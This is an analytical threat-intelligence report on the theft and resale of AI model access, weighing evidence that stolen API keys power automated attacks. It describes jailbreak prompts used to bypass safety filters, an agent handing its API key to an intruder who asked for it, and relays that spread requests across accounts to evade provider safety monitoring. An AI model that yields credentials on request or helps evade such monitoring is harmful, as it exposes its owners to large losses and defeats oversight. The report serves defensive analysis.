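Advertisements are still good evidence of what sellers think people want. The posts in Flare's analysis, republished by Fixed Intel, repeatedly offer discounts, bundles and freedom from limits. But one seller can post the same offer in ten places and sell nothing, and the price in a post is only what the seller hopes to get. A service that keeps taking subscriptions for months and apologises to customers when it breaks down is better evidence that people are paying, though an outsider can't tell from the shop whether it has 50 subscribers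 or 5,000.

Advertisements reveal even less about what customers do with the access. Sugue reports that thieves sold it to "other attackers", which suggests that the buyers were criminals too. Unit 42 looked at resale services more broadly and found that many users are developers who want cheap AI. It also warned that rival states can use the services to train their own models. All of these customers can share the same pool of stolen credentials, so the same victims are billed for their requests. To tell a developer from an attacker, an investigator needs to see the requests or the gateway's records of who sent them.

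## Evidence from outside Google: measurements, victims' accounts and court cases

Researchers outside Google have occasionally been able to read the prompts people sent to models through stolen access. In the clearest examples, from 2024, most prompts were unrelated to hacking. About 95% of the prompts Sysdig examined that year were role-play, in which the user chats with a model acting as a fictional character.

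Wiz's *LLMjacking for roleplaying campaign* describes a similar case, in which intruders made about 75,000 successful requests in 48 hours in August 2024, apparently mainly for a role-play site. They used prompts intended to get past the models' safety filters, and the answers included sexual and violent material, some of it involving the sexual exploitation of children. Providers ban accounts that generate such material, so these users have a reason to want stolen ones.

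Microsoft described a comparable business in its 2024–2025 civil case against a group it calls Storm-2139. The group systematically stole API keys from Microsoft's customers and used them to generate illicit content, according to Entro's *LLMjacking in the Wild*. Microsoft alleged that the group also built a relay that hid where requests came from and a web program for making images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, without the usual safety filters. Some members allegedly built the tools, and others supplied them to users at various prices.

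If Microsoft is right, criminals were already dividing this work among themselves two years before Google reported a "division of labor". Microsoft's complaint gives only one side's account and covers a single group. However, a lawsuit can link particular people to a scheme, which is usually not possible from a shop's advertisements.

The 2024 evidence is a poor guide to what buyers want now, because models have since become far more useful for programming and for long tasks. The buyers may have changed too. Sysdig found prompts mainly in English and Korean and didn't list Chinese among the other languages, whereas much of the 2026 reporting on resale concerns users in China.

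### Grey-market relays and their buyers

A grey-market relay unofficially resells model access. That access may be stolen, like an LLM Mixer's, or it may come from accounts that several customers share or that the operator opened against the provider's terms. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that the trade is thriving in mainland China, where neither Anthropic nor OpenAI officially supports users.

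A programmer in China may be willing to pay full price for a coding assistant but unable to buy it. Opening a Claude account takes a phone number, an overseas credit card and a matching billing address, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China. People in China can generally use ChatGPT with a foreign phone number, an international payment method and a virtual private network, which disguises their location. Anthropic goes further and bans accounts that it suspects people in China control. The press article *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* reports that users often complain of losing accounts without warning. A customer who uses a relay pays a local seller, and the relay's accounts risk the ban instead of the customer's.

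The restrictions haven't kept people out. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, people on Chinese social media immediately began posting their impressions of it. ChinaTalk also notes that Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person in April 2026, and hints that this is no surprise. Some of that use may come from China, but Singapore also has a large technology industry, so the figure is little help in estimating the size of the grey market.

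Some relays charge as little as 10% of Anthropic's official price. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, investigated how they can charge so little, and Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* summarises the findings. Some of the access they sell comes from stolen credentials. Relays also pass off other models as Claude, and collect customers' prompts and the models' answers to sell as training data.

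Only the first of these methods requires stealing access, so a 90% discount is weaker evidence of theft than it seems. Suppose a customer pays $1 for work that would cost $10 on Claude. A relay that sends the work to a cheaper model for 50 cents cheats the customer, but it makes a profit without stealing access from anyone. If it can also sell the conversation, it can charge even less.

China's Ministry of State Security warned about relays in June 2026, mainly because of leaks and unauthorised transfers of data abroad. The ministry has political reasons to discourage reliance on American models, but Qian's finding that relays harvest conversations suggests that the risk to customers is real.

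A large market in China is evidence of demand for resold access but not for attack tools, because many buyers want a model for ordinary work and can't buy it where they live.

### Keys traced from a supplier to bulk use

Wiz has come closest to following stolen access from the break-in to its heavy use. Its findings can't count as independent confirmation, because Google owns Wiz, and McCarthy and Ramati (2026) call GTIG "our internal partners" in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*. But the findings include a detailed timeline of the requests made with a stolen key, which press accounts of Mandiant's cases lack.

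The thefts happened at AI developer platforms, where programmers build and run software that uses models. These platforms often store customers' API keys so that the software can send requests. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) reports that at least nine of them disclosed security incidents in October 2026. By 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati had counted twenty more related incidents. No single flaw connects the October incidents, so treating them as one wave is Wiz's judgement, but the public reports all describe intruders searching for stored secrets, especially those that gave access to AI.

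OpenCode, which makes a coding assistant, was one of the nine. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that the break-in may have exposed keys belonging to 1.4% of the users of OpenCode's Console service. Social media posts described resulting bills of hundreds to thousands of dollars. The incident at the hosting company Zeabur also left customers with bills, and the company is shutting down because of it.

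Read and McCarthy followed two business keys whose theft they attribute to one of these break-ins. The first misuse came within 30 minutes of the reported theft and was a single request, part of a one-minute sweep that tested stolen keys from several organisations. The thief asked for Claude Fable 5.1, was refused, and then successfully tried Claude Opus 5.5. For days afterwards, each key received only 14 to 120 requests a day. Requests on the two keys came about a minute apart, which suggests that one program was checking whether both still worked.

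Heavy use of one key began four days after the first test. The thief tried a wide range of models and, some hours later, looked up the account's quotas. Bulk requests started 22 seconds later. Over the next 30 hours the thief made about 800,000 requests, stopping only when someone disabled the key. About 90% of the requests succeeded, and three quarters of those went to Anthropic's Opus models.

The 720,000 successful requests would cost $396,000 at the 55 cents used earlier for a long agent request, or at most $72,000 at the 10 cents or less that Unit 42's figures imply. The request rate was about 15 times that of the 2024 role-play case. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but the comparison makes the large bills in Google's report easier to believe.

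Google's description of charges that build up in "minutes or hours" fits the spending, but the four days of light use show that a thief may have held the key for much longer. An owner who had recognised the first test request could have cancelled the key before the charges became significant.

It is uncertain why the thief waited. Regular checks would make sense for someone holding keys to sell, and Read and McCarthy argue that brokers of model access have made such theft easy to profit from. They also mention demand from distillation, the copying of a model from its answers. OpenCode and CommandCode, another of the nine platforms, blamed their break-ins on distillation attempts. Distillation requires many answers from a strong model, so it could explain the 800,000 requests just as well as resale to many customers could. Wiz's tracing is strong evidence that someone stole the key and used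 it heavily, but it doesn't establish that anyone bought the access.

Thieves may have plenty of other keys. Unit 42 describes poisoned software packages that steal the credentials of developers who install them and then infect the developers' own releases. It warns that the credentials already stolen this way could supply relays for years. One such campaign affected Lightning AI, another of the nine platforms, before its October incident. Lightning AI blamed that incident on access to credentials, but it is unclear whether those credentials came from the earlier campaign.

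### Decoy servers and decoy credentials

A decoy has no legitimate users, so researchers can treat almost any use of it as hostile. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that Pillar Security's decoy AI servers attracted an average of 972 attack sessions a day between December 2025 and January 2026. Some of the attackers' infrastructure was tied to a marketplace that offered access to more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the official price. The marketplace's tests of the decoys came, on average, two to eight hours after public scans of the internet, so its operator was probably reading the scan results or running similar scans.

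This is good evidence that a reseller was looking for unprotected servers, but the total of 35,000 sessions overstates the reseller's activity. By late January, 60% of the attack traffic came from operations that Cohen and Fogel attribute to a different attacker, who was looking for servers that connect models to files, databases and other internal systems. A decoy also records only attempts to use it, so it can't show how much access the marketplace sold, or to whom.

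In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, a researcher who publishes as hrbrmstr (2026) describes leaving fake Amazon cloud credentials on decoy servers and receiving an alert whenever anyone used them. In six days around the start of September 2026, six machines rented from Google's cloud took more than 50 sets of credentials. On two occasions, a thief tried to reach Amazon's cheapest text model within ten seconds of taking a credential. The credentials carried no permissions, so every attempt to use a model failed.

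The thief's program also searched for the settings files of several coding assistants, which supports the finding in Google's September tracker that thieves had begun to collect them. The evidence comes from machines that hrbrmstr and a colleague run, and hrbrmstr has no apparent connection with Google's investigations.

The purpose is less certain. hrbrmstr suggests that the thief could have been checking credentials before reselling them, looking for free model use, or finding out what else the credentials gave access to. The thief in Wiz's case asked for a premium model first, and so learned whether the key worked and something about its value. People also steal cloud credentials for many reasons besides AI. Another thief, for example, tried hrbrmstr's decoys on services for sending email and text messages.

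Entro left working Amazon keys on public websites, and someone used one in under ten minutes. These studies measured time differently. Entro's timing includes the thief's search for the key, hrbrmstr's starts when the thief took it, and Pillar Security's starts with a scan. The studies all found that automated programs do much of the searching and testing, but their times can't show whether thieves became faster from one study to the next.

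Decoys have also caught attacks on the gateways that companies use to reach models. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* reports that attackers exploited a flaw that made the LiteLLM gateway accept an invalid credential, then asked which models were available. This fits Google's forecast of more attacks on such software, although the attackers could also have wanted the tools and data connected to the gateway.

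### Victims' own accounts

Victims can describe losses too small to reach an incident response firm. Kirk describes a software architect who in April 2026 found a $25,000 charge for model use he had not authorised. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports on three developers in Mexico who normally spent $180 a month. In February 2026 someone apparently stole their key and ran up about $82,000 in two days, mostly on Google's Gemini models.

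The developers say they asked Google to reduce the bill and it offered no adjustment. If so, a small company faced a charge equal to 38 years of its normal spending. The story comes from one developer's Reddit post, written while the team had an interest in putting pressure on Google, but it fits Unit 42's finding that victims had little recourse.

The largest losses are harder to count because different reports may describe the same victim. Kirk also mentions an organisation that lost nearly $1 million, which may be the victim that Unit 42 or Google describes. News coverage makes cases seem more numerous by repeating them. Smith's *AI Token Jacking*, for example, retells Unit 42's case.

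The fullest account from a named victim comes from METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. In March 2026, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server through a largely AI-written web application. A flaw in the application silently turned off the login check, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching newly registered websites for AI-related words. The attacker then got an API key by asking one of the agents for it.

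Over three weeks the attacker used the key for model requests worth about $600,000, the sum in the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR did not lose that money, because the model's developer had given it the credits for free. The developer bore the cost of running the models, which was probably less than the credits were worth.

METR's case differs from the sudden spikes in Google's report. The unauthorized use averaged about $29,000 a day, less than a third of Google's figure of $100,000, and continued for three weeks before anyone stopped it. METR often runs very large tests, so heavy use and error messages did not seem strange. Only some staff could see on its dashboard which requests had hit a rate limit. There was no bill to alert anyone, and METR could not set a spending limit on that type of key.

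METR had little to gain from publishing these mistakes, which makes its account more credible than most vendors' anonymous cases. It did show the text to several AI companies it works with and made minor wording changes. METR doesn't say what the attacker used the models for, so the theft could have supplied a reseller or one person with a large project.

In May, METR faced a separate campaign after someone warned it that financially motivated hackers were targeting it and might want access to the most advanced models. The attackers tried stolen passwords, sent phishing messages to staff and made heavy use of AI agents to search for flaws. METR found no sign that they had reached any non-public data. If the warning was right about their aim, they were using automated attacks to get model access, the reverse of buying stolen access to carry out attacks.

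## Attackers' servers and tools: where automated attacks get their models

A victim's records can show how much a thief spent on models, but rarely what the thief used them for. An attacker's own server can show more, because it may hold the attack program, data from victims and the settings that connect the program to a model. Attackers sometimes leave such servers open to the internet by mistake, and Google's evidence about exploit_agent comes from one of them. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that exploit_agent was found on an exposed staging server, a machine that attackers use to prepare and launch operations.

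### How exploit_agent works

When a software maker releases a new version of a program to fix a security flaw, anyone who has both versions can compare them, and the changed lines often reveal the flaw. For example, if the new version checks that a visitor has logged in before it shows a page, the old version probably didn't. Many owners take days or weeks to install a fix, and until then their systems have a flaw that attackers can work out. Security specialists call this an n-day flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about it.

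Attackers have long compared software versions by hand, and exploit_agent automates the comparison. According to Otto, the system links several AI agents that continuously compare the code of popular web applications (the programs that run websites) before and after each fix. It infers the flaw from the change, writes an exploit (code that takes advantage of the flaw) and launches it without a person's approval.

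The server also held scripts for the later stages of a break-in. Some explored a victim's internal network or guessed passwords. Others installed webshells, small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells.

GTIG thinks attackers may find n-days more efficient than zero-days for this kind of work. Riley explains that a fix gives the model a limited amount of material to examine, whereas a search for an unknown flaw could cover a whole program.

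Models still write many exploits that fail. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most didn't work and that AI had probably written them. An automated system can try one draft after another at little cost to its operator, but each attempt may leave more traces that make such tools easier to detect.

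### What Google found on the server, and what it left open

The server that held exploit_agent also held data from victims, which suggested that the operator was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The code contained comments in Russian, but Google did not name a group or a state. Information Age reports that the comments come from one installation and suggest that a Russian speaker developed the system, operated it, or both. The developer and the operator could be different people, since attackers often share and sell their tools.

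The press accounts give no number of victims. The stolen data shows that somebody broke into real systems, but exploit_agent may not have made every break-in, because the operator also had password-guessing scripts. Google's analyst Kelli Vanderlee said that the attacker had used models all the way to unauthorised access, so Google presumably has evidence connecting the system to at least one intrusion.

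Google's claim of a "first" is narrower than some headlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Google reports first-ever autonomous AI cyberattack without human oversight* quotes the tracker's statement that attackers used AI to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation". That covers finding a flaw and using it to get in. A person still had to install the system and give it API keys, and may have chosen the software it watched and decided what to do with the stolen data. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was more cautious, telling Information Age that the system was "set up to go from a published security fix to an attempted break-in".

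It is also unclear how far the finding goes beyond what Google had seen by September, when CyberInsider reported that GTIG had not observed attackers using fully automated systems to find and exploit zero-days in real targets. Because exploit_agent starts from published fixes, it is not an example of that either. It is still a serious development, since most organisations are exposed to n-days whenever they are slow to install an update. The claim covers only what Google has identified, so someone with a better-hidden server could have done the same thing earlier.

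### The models behind exploit_agent

The operator had connected exploit_agent to several frontier models (the most capable commercial ones) and several locally hosted models. The published accounts don't name the models or explain what each one was used for.

Attackers have good reasons to use both frontier and local models. A frontier model is likely to be better at hard steps, such as working out a flaw from a few changed lines of code, but its provider can see the requests and close the account. A local model avoids both problems, and its operator can remove safety training that would make it refuse. An attacker with several models can also switch to another after losing an account.

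The settings file gives the best clue to where the attackers' models come from. In a comment, the developer tells whoever sets up the system to enter the API keys for "auto-exploitation" "right here, not in the chat". The mention of a chat suggests that the operator also typed instructions to an AI assistant, perhaps while building the system. A key pasted into a conversation would remain in its history, where other people might find it. The comment shows that the developer expected users to have keys for commercial models and wanted them to handle the keys carefully.

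Otto, Riley, Information Age and The Jerusalem Post do not report whether these keys were stolen, bought from a reseller or paid for legitimately by the operator, so exploit_agent can't serve as an example of an attack that ran on stolen access.

Even a complete copy of the settings file might not settle the question, because an API key looks the same whether its holder opened the account or stole the key. The address the program sends its requests to would be more useful. If it belonged to a gateway instead of a model provider, the operator was probably a reseller's customer. A provider could also look up the account behind one of its own keys and ask the owner about the requests. Google could do this for a Gemini key but would need other companies' help with theirs.

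"Local" describes where a model runs. The machine could be the attacker's own, rented or hijacked, so the term doesn't show who paid for the computing power either. If Google is right that UNC6508 used its victims' clouds, that group's models were local but ran on stolen computing power.

### The six-hour harvesting operation

Google's September tracker described an attack in which the victim's cloud account clearly supplied part of what the attacker needed. In the second quarter of 2026, an attacker apparently seeking money broke into an organisation's cloud and used it to steal credentials from others. ITPro reports that the attacker planned, built and ran the whole campaign in under six hours, using an AI coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of instructions for agents.

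The agents followed playbooks written as ordinary text files. They managed scans for weaknesses, dealt with errors and switched between internet addresses without continuous human direction. They collected thousands of third-party credentials. According to CyberInsider, GTIG's researchers saw nothing new in the hacking techniques and considered the operation's speed and independence more important.

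Another advantage of working from the victim's cloud was that the scans came from a legitimate company's addresses. Other organisations would have had less reason to block these than the address of a server known for attacks.

The victim therefore supplied the computing power and the addresses, but the model access could have come from elsewhere. An attacker can run agents on a hijacked server and connect them to a chatbot subscription in the attacker's own name. The reports on the operation do not identify the chatbot or who paid for it.

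#### Could the stolen credentials restock the market?

An LLM Mixer constantly needs new credentials, and a harvesting system could supply them in bulk. The system collects every secret it can find, sorts them by service and tests which still work. The operator can then sell the keys for AI models, and perhaps some cloud credentials, to a gateway and sell the rest to other buyers.

Reports of the six-hour operation do not break down the thousands of credentials by type, so it isn't known whether any were for AI services. The same tracker has better evidence of stolen AI credentials from another exposed server Google found, which had a platform called "Recon" that used agents to look for targets and weaknesses. CyberInsider reports that Recon's dashboard could organise and test more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. Nothing published connects Recon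 to the six-hour operation.

Even a small share of such a collection could give a gateway a good deal of capacity if it included a few keys with high limits. If one in a hundred of Recon's secrets were a working key for a model service, its operator would have had about 238 keys. One business key that Wiz followed in October was used for around 800,000 requests in 30 hours. Most stolen keys would have much lower limits, and a collection of secrets may contain duplicates and old passwords.

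Thieves have other customers besides resellers. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) reports that TeamPCP works with ransomware and extortion groups. Those groups want a way into a company, and a cloud credential that opens its files may be worth more to them than to a reseller of model access. The share of stolen AI credentials that goes from automated harvesting to resellers is unknown.

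Harvesting agents need a model to work, and some of the keys they find would give access to one, so in theory they could run on the access they steal. Neither the six-hour operation nor Recon shows an attacker doing this.

### PaperCut and the open-source attack tools

In late August 2026, attackers combined two zero-days in print management servers made by the Australian company PaperCut. Once the flaws became public, AI shortened the time other attackers needed to exploit them. Within a day of disclosure, the security company Huntress and other researchers had used LLMs to produce working exploits. Riley reports that a campaign four days after disclosure, tracked by the monitoring company GreyNoise, probably also used LLMs to build its exploits. The campaign hit hundreds of organisations, and at one, the attackers took over an administrator account for the whole network within minutes.

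Information Age adds that LLMs helped test known flaws and compile lists of targets. Neither account names the models or says where the attackers got access to them. The researchers presumably used models they had paid for, so an attacker might not have needed the underground market to do the same work.

The wider figures reveal little about AI's part in finding such flaws. Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August, compared with 11 a month earlier in 2026 and an average of eight a month in 2025. Otto cites this count as a sign of growing speed, but it includes every exploited zero-day, whether or not anyone used a model to find it.

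Google's November tracker also covers attackers who used open-source tools built for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its systems and report the weaknesses. One attacker used CAIRN, which coordinates several agents, during an intrusion in the US aerospace sector. Another ran a customised platform based on PentAGI from late August to early October and scanned a wide range of organisations in Asia for flaws. The tools automated particular steps of these operations. Google reported that exploit_agent carried out a whole attack alone, but did not report this of CAIRN or the PentAGI-based platform.

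An open-source framework of this kind is free to download and gives agents their instructions and tools. The attacker normally still has to supply a model, either through an API key or on a machine that can run an open-weight model. Finding CAIRN or PentAGI in an intrusion is therefore evidence that the attacker had access to a model, but it doesn't show where the model came from. The accounts of these two cases don't identify the models or their source.

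### Attacks that model providers found themselves

The model is easiest to identify when its own provider discovers the attack. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had detected an espionage campaign run through Claude that September. It judged that the attackers were probably sponsored by the Chinese state and estimated that AI agents did 80% to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets worldwide. People chose the targets and made the most important decisions.

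Anthropic said the attackers misused accounts, which it then banned, but it did not describe the case as theft from another customer. The attackers most likely used their own accounts. Attackers working from China would have had to get around Anthropic's restrictions, but nobody else would have received the bill.

The main difference from exploit_agent is how much people still had to decide. Anthropic (2026) reported the same limit in its September 2026 threat intelligence report. Most of the operations it described used AI to carry out or coordinate attacks, often with several agents, but people still set the targets and reviewed the stolen data. One Russian espionage group had gone further with its tools, using a workflow that automatically rebuilt and redeployed any that security products detected.

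SiliconANGLE reports that a group with alleged links to China also used Google's own model, Gemini, to design an automated system for the early stages of an intrusion. Google disabled the assets involved while the group was still trying to build the system.

These cases may overstate how often attackers use their own accounts, because providers can't see models run locally or identify the customers of a gateway that uses other people's keys.

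Servers recovered by outsiders avoid some of this bias. OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a hijacked server whose owner copied the attacker's working folder. The attacker had installed Anthropic's Claude Code and used it to run most of the attacks, with limited use of OpenAI's Codex. Both are coding agents that run on the user's machine but send their requests to models in a data centre, so the attacker needed an account or key for each. The installed programs don't show who owned those accounts or keys.

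Other recovered material shows how much one person can do with such agents. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* describes one operator who ran 66 operations in 16 days and reached 48 systems. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes another who used a system of 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries. Work on this scale needs dependable model access for days at a time, which a stolen key can't guarantee.

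### Attack tools running on other people's models

More direct evidence of attackers using unauthorised access comes from smaller cases. ThreatCluster, reposting research by the security company Zenity, describes visitors who connected attack tools to decoy AI servers. One connected Strix, an agent-based tool for testing security, and gave it a live target. Another checked which models a server offered, then sent it a set of tools for attacking networks, websites and cloud accounts. That visitor hadn't chosen a target and was apparently still setting up.

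In March 2026 a third visitor connected Codex to a decoy LiteLLM gateway, using a placeholder key that the researchers had deliberately left in place. This is weaker evidence, because most people use Codex for ordinary programming and the visitor may only have wanted to use it for free.

These cases show that some people try to run attacks using someone else's models. However, they found unprotected servers themselves and did not need a reseller.

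Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* comes closer to linking stolen keys with automated crime. It describes a Russian-speaking man who had spent five years running a pro-Trump Telegram channel with about 17,000 subscribers. In September 2025 he began using AI to write the channel's posts, steal credentials and run a cryptocurrency fraud aimed at Americans. He got Gemini to ignore its safety rules and used it to set up servers, work out victims' likely passwords and rotate stolen API keys.

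People rotate keys when each one may fail or reach its limit, so he may well have used the stolen keys to run Gemini at their owners' expense. But API keys also give access to many services unrelated to AI. And the campaign was mainly fraud and propaganda, which require much less from a model than the exploits that exploit_agent wrote.

Where criminals get their models probably depends on what they want to do. Rapid7 found that criminals at the lower end of the market often relied on free tools and stolen access to legitimate AI services by default, while some services at the upper end claimed to host their own models. Intezer's *How attackers are gaining access to LLM inference* lists other routes, including public services that require no key and model servers left open. It describes the models sold on underground forums as adequate for phishing messages and simple malware but much weaker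 than frontier models. An attacker who wants agents to work alone for hours therefore has reason to look for frontier access, and a stolen key is one of several ways to get it.

The following table compares the sources of model access in the main campaigns.

| Campaign | What AI automated | Models | Source of model access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage through Claude, detected September 2025 | An estimated 80–90% of tactical work against about 30 targets | Claude | Probably the attackers' own accounts |
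| Pro-Trump Telegram channel and fraud, AI use from September 2025 | Posts, server set-up, password guessing and key rotation | Gemini | Possibly stolen API keys |
| Six-hour credential harvesting, second quarter of 2026 | Scanning, error handling and changes of internet address | Unnamed AI coding chatbot | Unknown; the cloud computing was stolen |
| PaperCut campaign, August 2026 | Testing flaws, listing targets and probably writing exploits | Unnamed LLMs | Unknown |
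| Scanning in Asia with PentAGI, August to October 2026 | Searching for flaws | Unnamed | Unknown |
| US aerospace intrusion with CAIRN, reported November 2026 | Particular steps of the intrusion | Unnamed | Unknown |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Comparing software versions, writing exploits and launching them | Several unnamed frontier and local models | Partly local; origin of the API keys unknown |

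## Does resold access feed automated attacks? The argument tested

In a statement that Sugue quotes alongside the 2 November report, GTIG's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that locking down models and computing power would "protect the broader community from a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

Hultquist did not spell out the reasoning, but the claim seems to need four premises:

1. Automated attacks use a lot of paid model time.
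2. Stolen access is plentiful and cheap.
3. Attackers use stolen access to run their attacks.
4. Without stolen access, they would attack less.

The last is the hardest to establish, because it concerns what attackers would do in circumstances that nobody has observed.

### How much model time an attack uses

Some attackers use a great deal of model access. Google reported in its May tracker that APT45, a North Korean group, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to study known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. The operator of exploit_agent also pays for every comparison of two software versions, even when it reveals nothing useful.

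A single break-in can be fairly cheap. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina that Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike described at a conference. The attacker chose the target and asked a model to find a way in, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. If the agent sent a request every 30 seconds for 90 minutes, its 180 requests would have cost $99 at the 55 cents used earlier for a long agent request, or $18 at 10 cents each.

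Neither sum would deter a criminal with a promising target. Giving 10,000 organisations the same attention would cost between $180,000 and $990,000, which most criminals could not pay.

Other attacks need very little from a model. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program in Google's May tracker, sends a description of the phone's screen to one of Google's small, cheap models and gets back instructions on where to tap. Attackers can also scan the internet and guess passwords with ordinary software, and use a model only to decide what to try next.

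The premise therefore holds mainly for people who set agents to examine many targets closely. But they are the people who could cause a "deluge", so this limit barely weakens Hultquist's claim. Cost seems to have held some criminals back. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) listed high costs among the barriers to criminals' use of AI, along with restricted access and little incentive to change tactics. They thought all three barriers were starting to weaken by July.

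### What a discount changes

Hultquist had made the economic argument before in a Financial Times interview, which 龙玥 (Long Yue) summarises in Chinese in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”* ("Hackers target the AI 'gold mine'"). Hultquist argued that attackers get computing power for far less than defenders, who pay full price.

It is less clear that the supply is plentiful. Underground prices more than doubled in 2026, and attackers share it with programmers, role-players and other customers not interested in hacking. But an attacker can reach many targets with one key that has enough credit. The thief who used about $600,000 worth of METR's credits could have spent $5 on each of 120,000 targets.

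**A hypothetical example.** Suppose that model use costs $5 a target at list price, and that one target in 1,000 yields any money. The attacker then spends $5,000 on models for each success, and has to gain at least that much from it:

break-even gain per success = model cost per target ÷ share of targets that yield money

At a discount of 97%, the largest reported, the cost falls to $0.15 a target, and an attacker needs to make only $150 from each success to break even. An attacker who makes $1,000 from each success would lose an average of $4 a target at list price but earn $0.85 at the discounted price. The discount therefore makes it profitable to attack small businesses that were not worth attacking before. The number of attacks could also grow, because a budget of $10,000 covers 2,000 targets at list price and about 67,000 at the discount.

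Many buyers would get a smaller discount. At 50% off, in the middle of the range that Pillar Security found on one marketplace, the break-even gain is $2,500.

Attackers have costs besides models. Someone may have to check the agents' work, negotiate a ransom or launder the proceeds. The next table adds two such costs to the example.

| Other costs | Break-even gain at list price | Break-even gain at a 97% discount |
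|---|---|---|
| None | $5,000 | $150 |
| $20 of labour for each target | $25,000 | $20,150 |
| $10,000 of labour for each success | $15,000 | $10,150 |

If each target takes $20 of labour, the discount lowers the break-even gain by only 19%. The discount also matters little to a ransomware group that expects $500,000 from a victim, because it would profit at any of these prices, or to a spy agency, which does not need to profit.

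Much of the saving comes from using AI at all. The computer scientist Craig Costello told Information Age that AI "lowers the cost of work" for which smaller criminal groups might once have needed a specialist. If a specialist charges $100 to examine a target and a model can do it for $5 at list price, switching to the model saves $95. Using stolen access at 15 cents saves another $4.85. That discount becomes important once an attacker has automated nearly everything else, because the model may then be the largest remaining cost. An attack system that needs no human approval, like exploit_agent, comes close to that level of automation.

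### Concealment

Stolen access also hides the attacker from the provider, which may matter more than price to a spy or a careful criminal.

A provider looks for misuse partly by watching what an account does over time. A single request to explain a change in a program's code looks harmless, because programmers make such requests all day, but a series of 100 requests that moves on to writing an exploit and testing it on a company's website looks suspicious. If a gateway spreads those 100 requests evenly over 20 accounts and mixes them with other customers' work, the provider sees only five on each account.

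Routing an attacker's requests through stolen accounts weakens several of the provider's defences. When the provider bans an account, the victim loses it and the gateway sends the attacker's next request through another. An identity check does not help if the victim passed it. An investigator who asks the provider for the account holder's name gets the victim's, and must then find the gateway's operator, who may not have kept records.

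Google's analysts similarly warned in May that tools for combining accounts could "mask individual traffic patterns from safety monitoring". Google had seen two China-linked groups seeking this kind of concealment. One, UNC6201, tried to use a public program that opens premium accounts and cancels them immediately. The other, UNC5673, which has targeted governments in South and Southeast Asia, used a relay to pool accounts with several AI companies. Google did not describe these accounts as stolen, so an attacker may be able to get much of the concealment without stealing anything.

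A stolen corporate account can still hide an attacker better than a new one, because it has a history of payment and ordinary use. Hultquist pointed out in the Financial Times interview that a company expects its usage to jump when it has just installed AI systems, and may not notice that some of the increase comes from an intruder.

Some attackers plan for losing access. PROMPTSPY's operators can send the program a new Gemini API key while it is running on a victim's phone, so blocking one key does not disable it for long. This method requires spare keys, though operators could get them by opening accounts under false names.

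A gateway conceals who sent a request but not its content, so the provider's filters can still block the request and the model can still refuse it. A company's account normally used to summarise invoices will also look suspicious if it is used to request exploits. Google's analysts add that providers can use network data to recognise relays.

### The buyer's risks

Attackers who buy from a reseller take the same risks as other customers, but losing access can hurt them more. A programmer can wait for it to return, but if an attacker's agent stops halfway through a break-in, it may leave traces for defenders to find in the meantime.

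A reseller that substitutes a weaker model also takes away part of the saving. If the substitute in the earlier example succeeds against one target in 5,000 instead of one in 1,000, the break-even gain rises from $150 to $750. The attacker may not know why so many attacks are failing.

The greatest risk to an attacker using resold access is probably that the reseller reads the attacker's requests, which may contain targets' names, details of their security flaws and passwords already stolen from them. The reseller could break into the same companies first, sell the information or blackmail the attacker. Police who seized the gateway's server would get the same information.

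A skilled group with a valuable target therefore has good reason to avoid resellers and steal its own keys or run its own model. Resold access probably appeals more to people who attack many low-value targets and have less to lose if someone reads their requests.

### The British warning and other evidence of use

The strongest support from outside Google comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), three NCSC officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Organisations in several sectors had reported attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", a class of tools that includes CAIRN and PentAGI.

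According to Johnson, the officials wrote that attackers could now work quickly, persistently and at low cost by combining these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Unlike Google, the NCSC does not sell AI models, and it hears from organisations that may never have hired Mandiant. Its warning is good evidence that government specialists consider illicit resale an actual, not just possible, source of models for attacks.

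Still, the word "or" leaves open how many attackers use resellers, and the sentence would be true even if nearly all of them used open models. Neither Johnson nor Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, mentions a specific attacker who bought access from a reseller. The officials may also have drawn on Google's LLMjacking report, published three weeks earlier.

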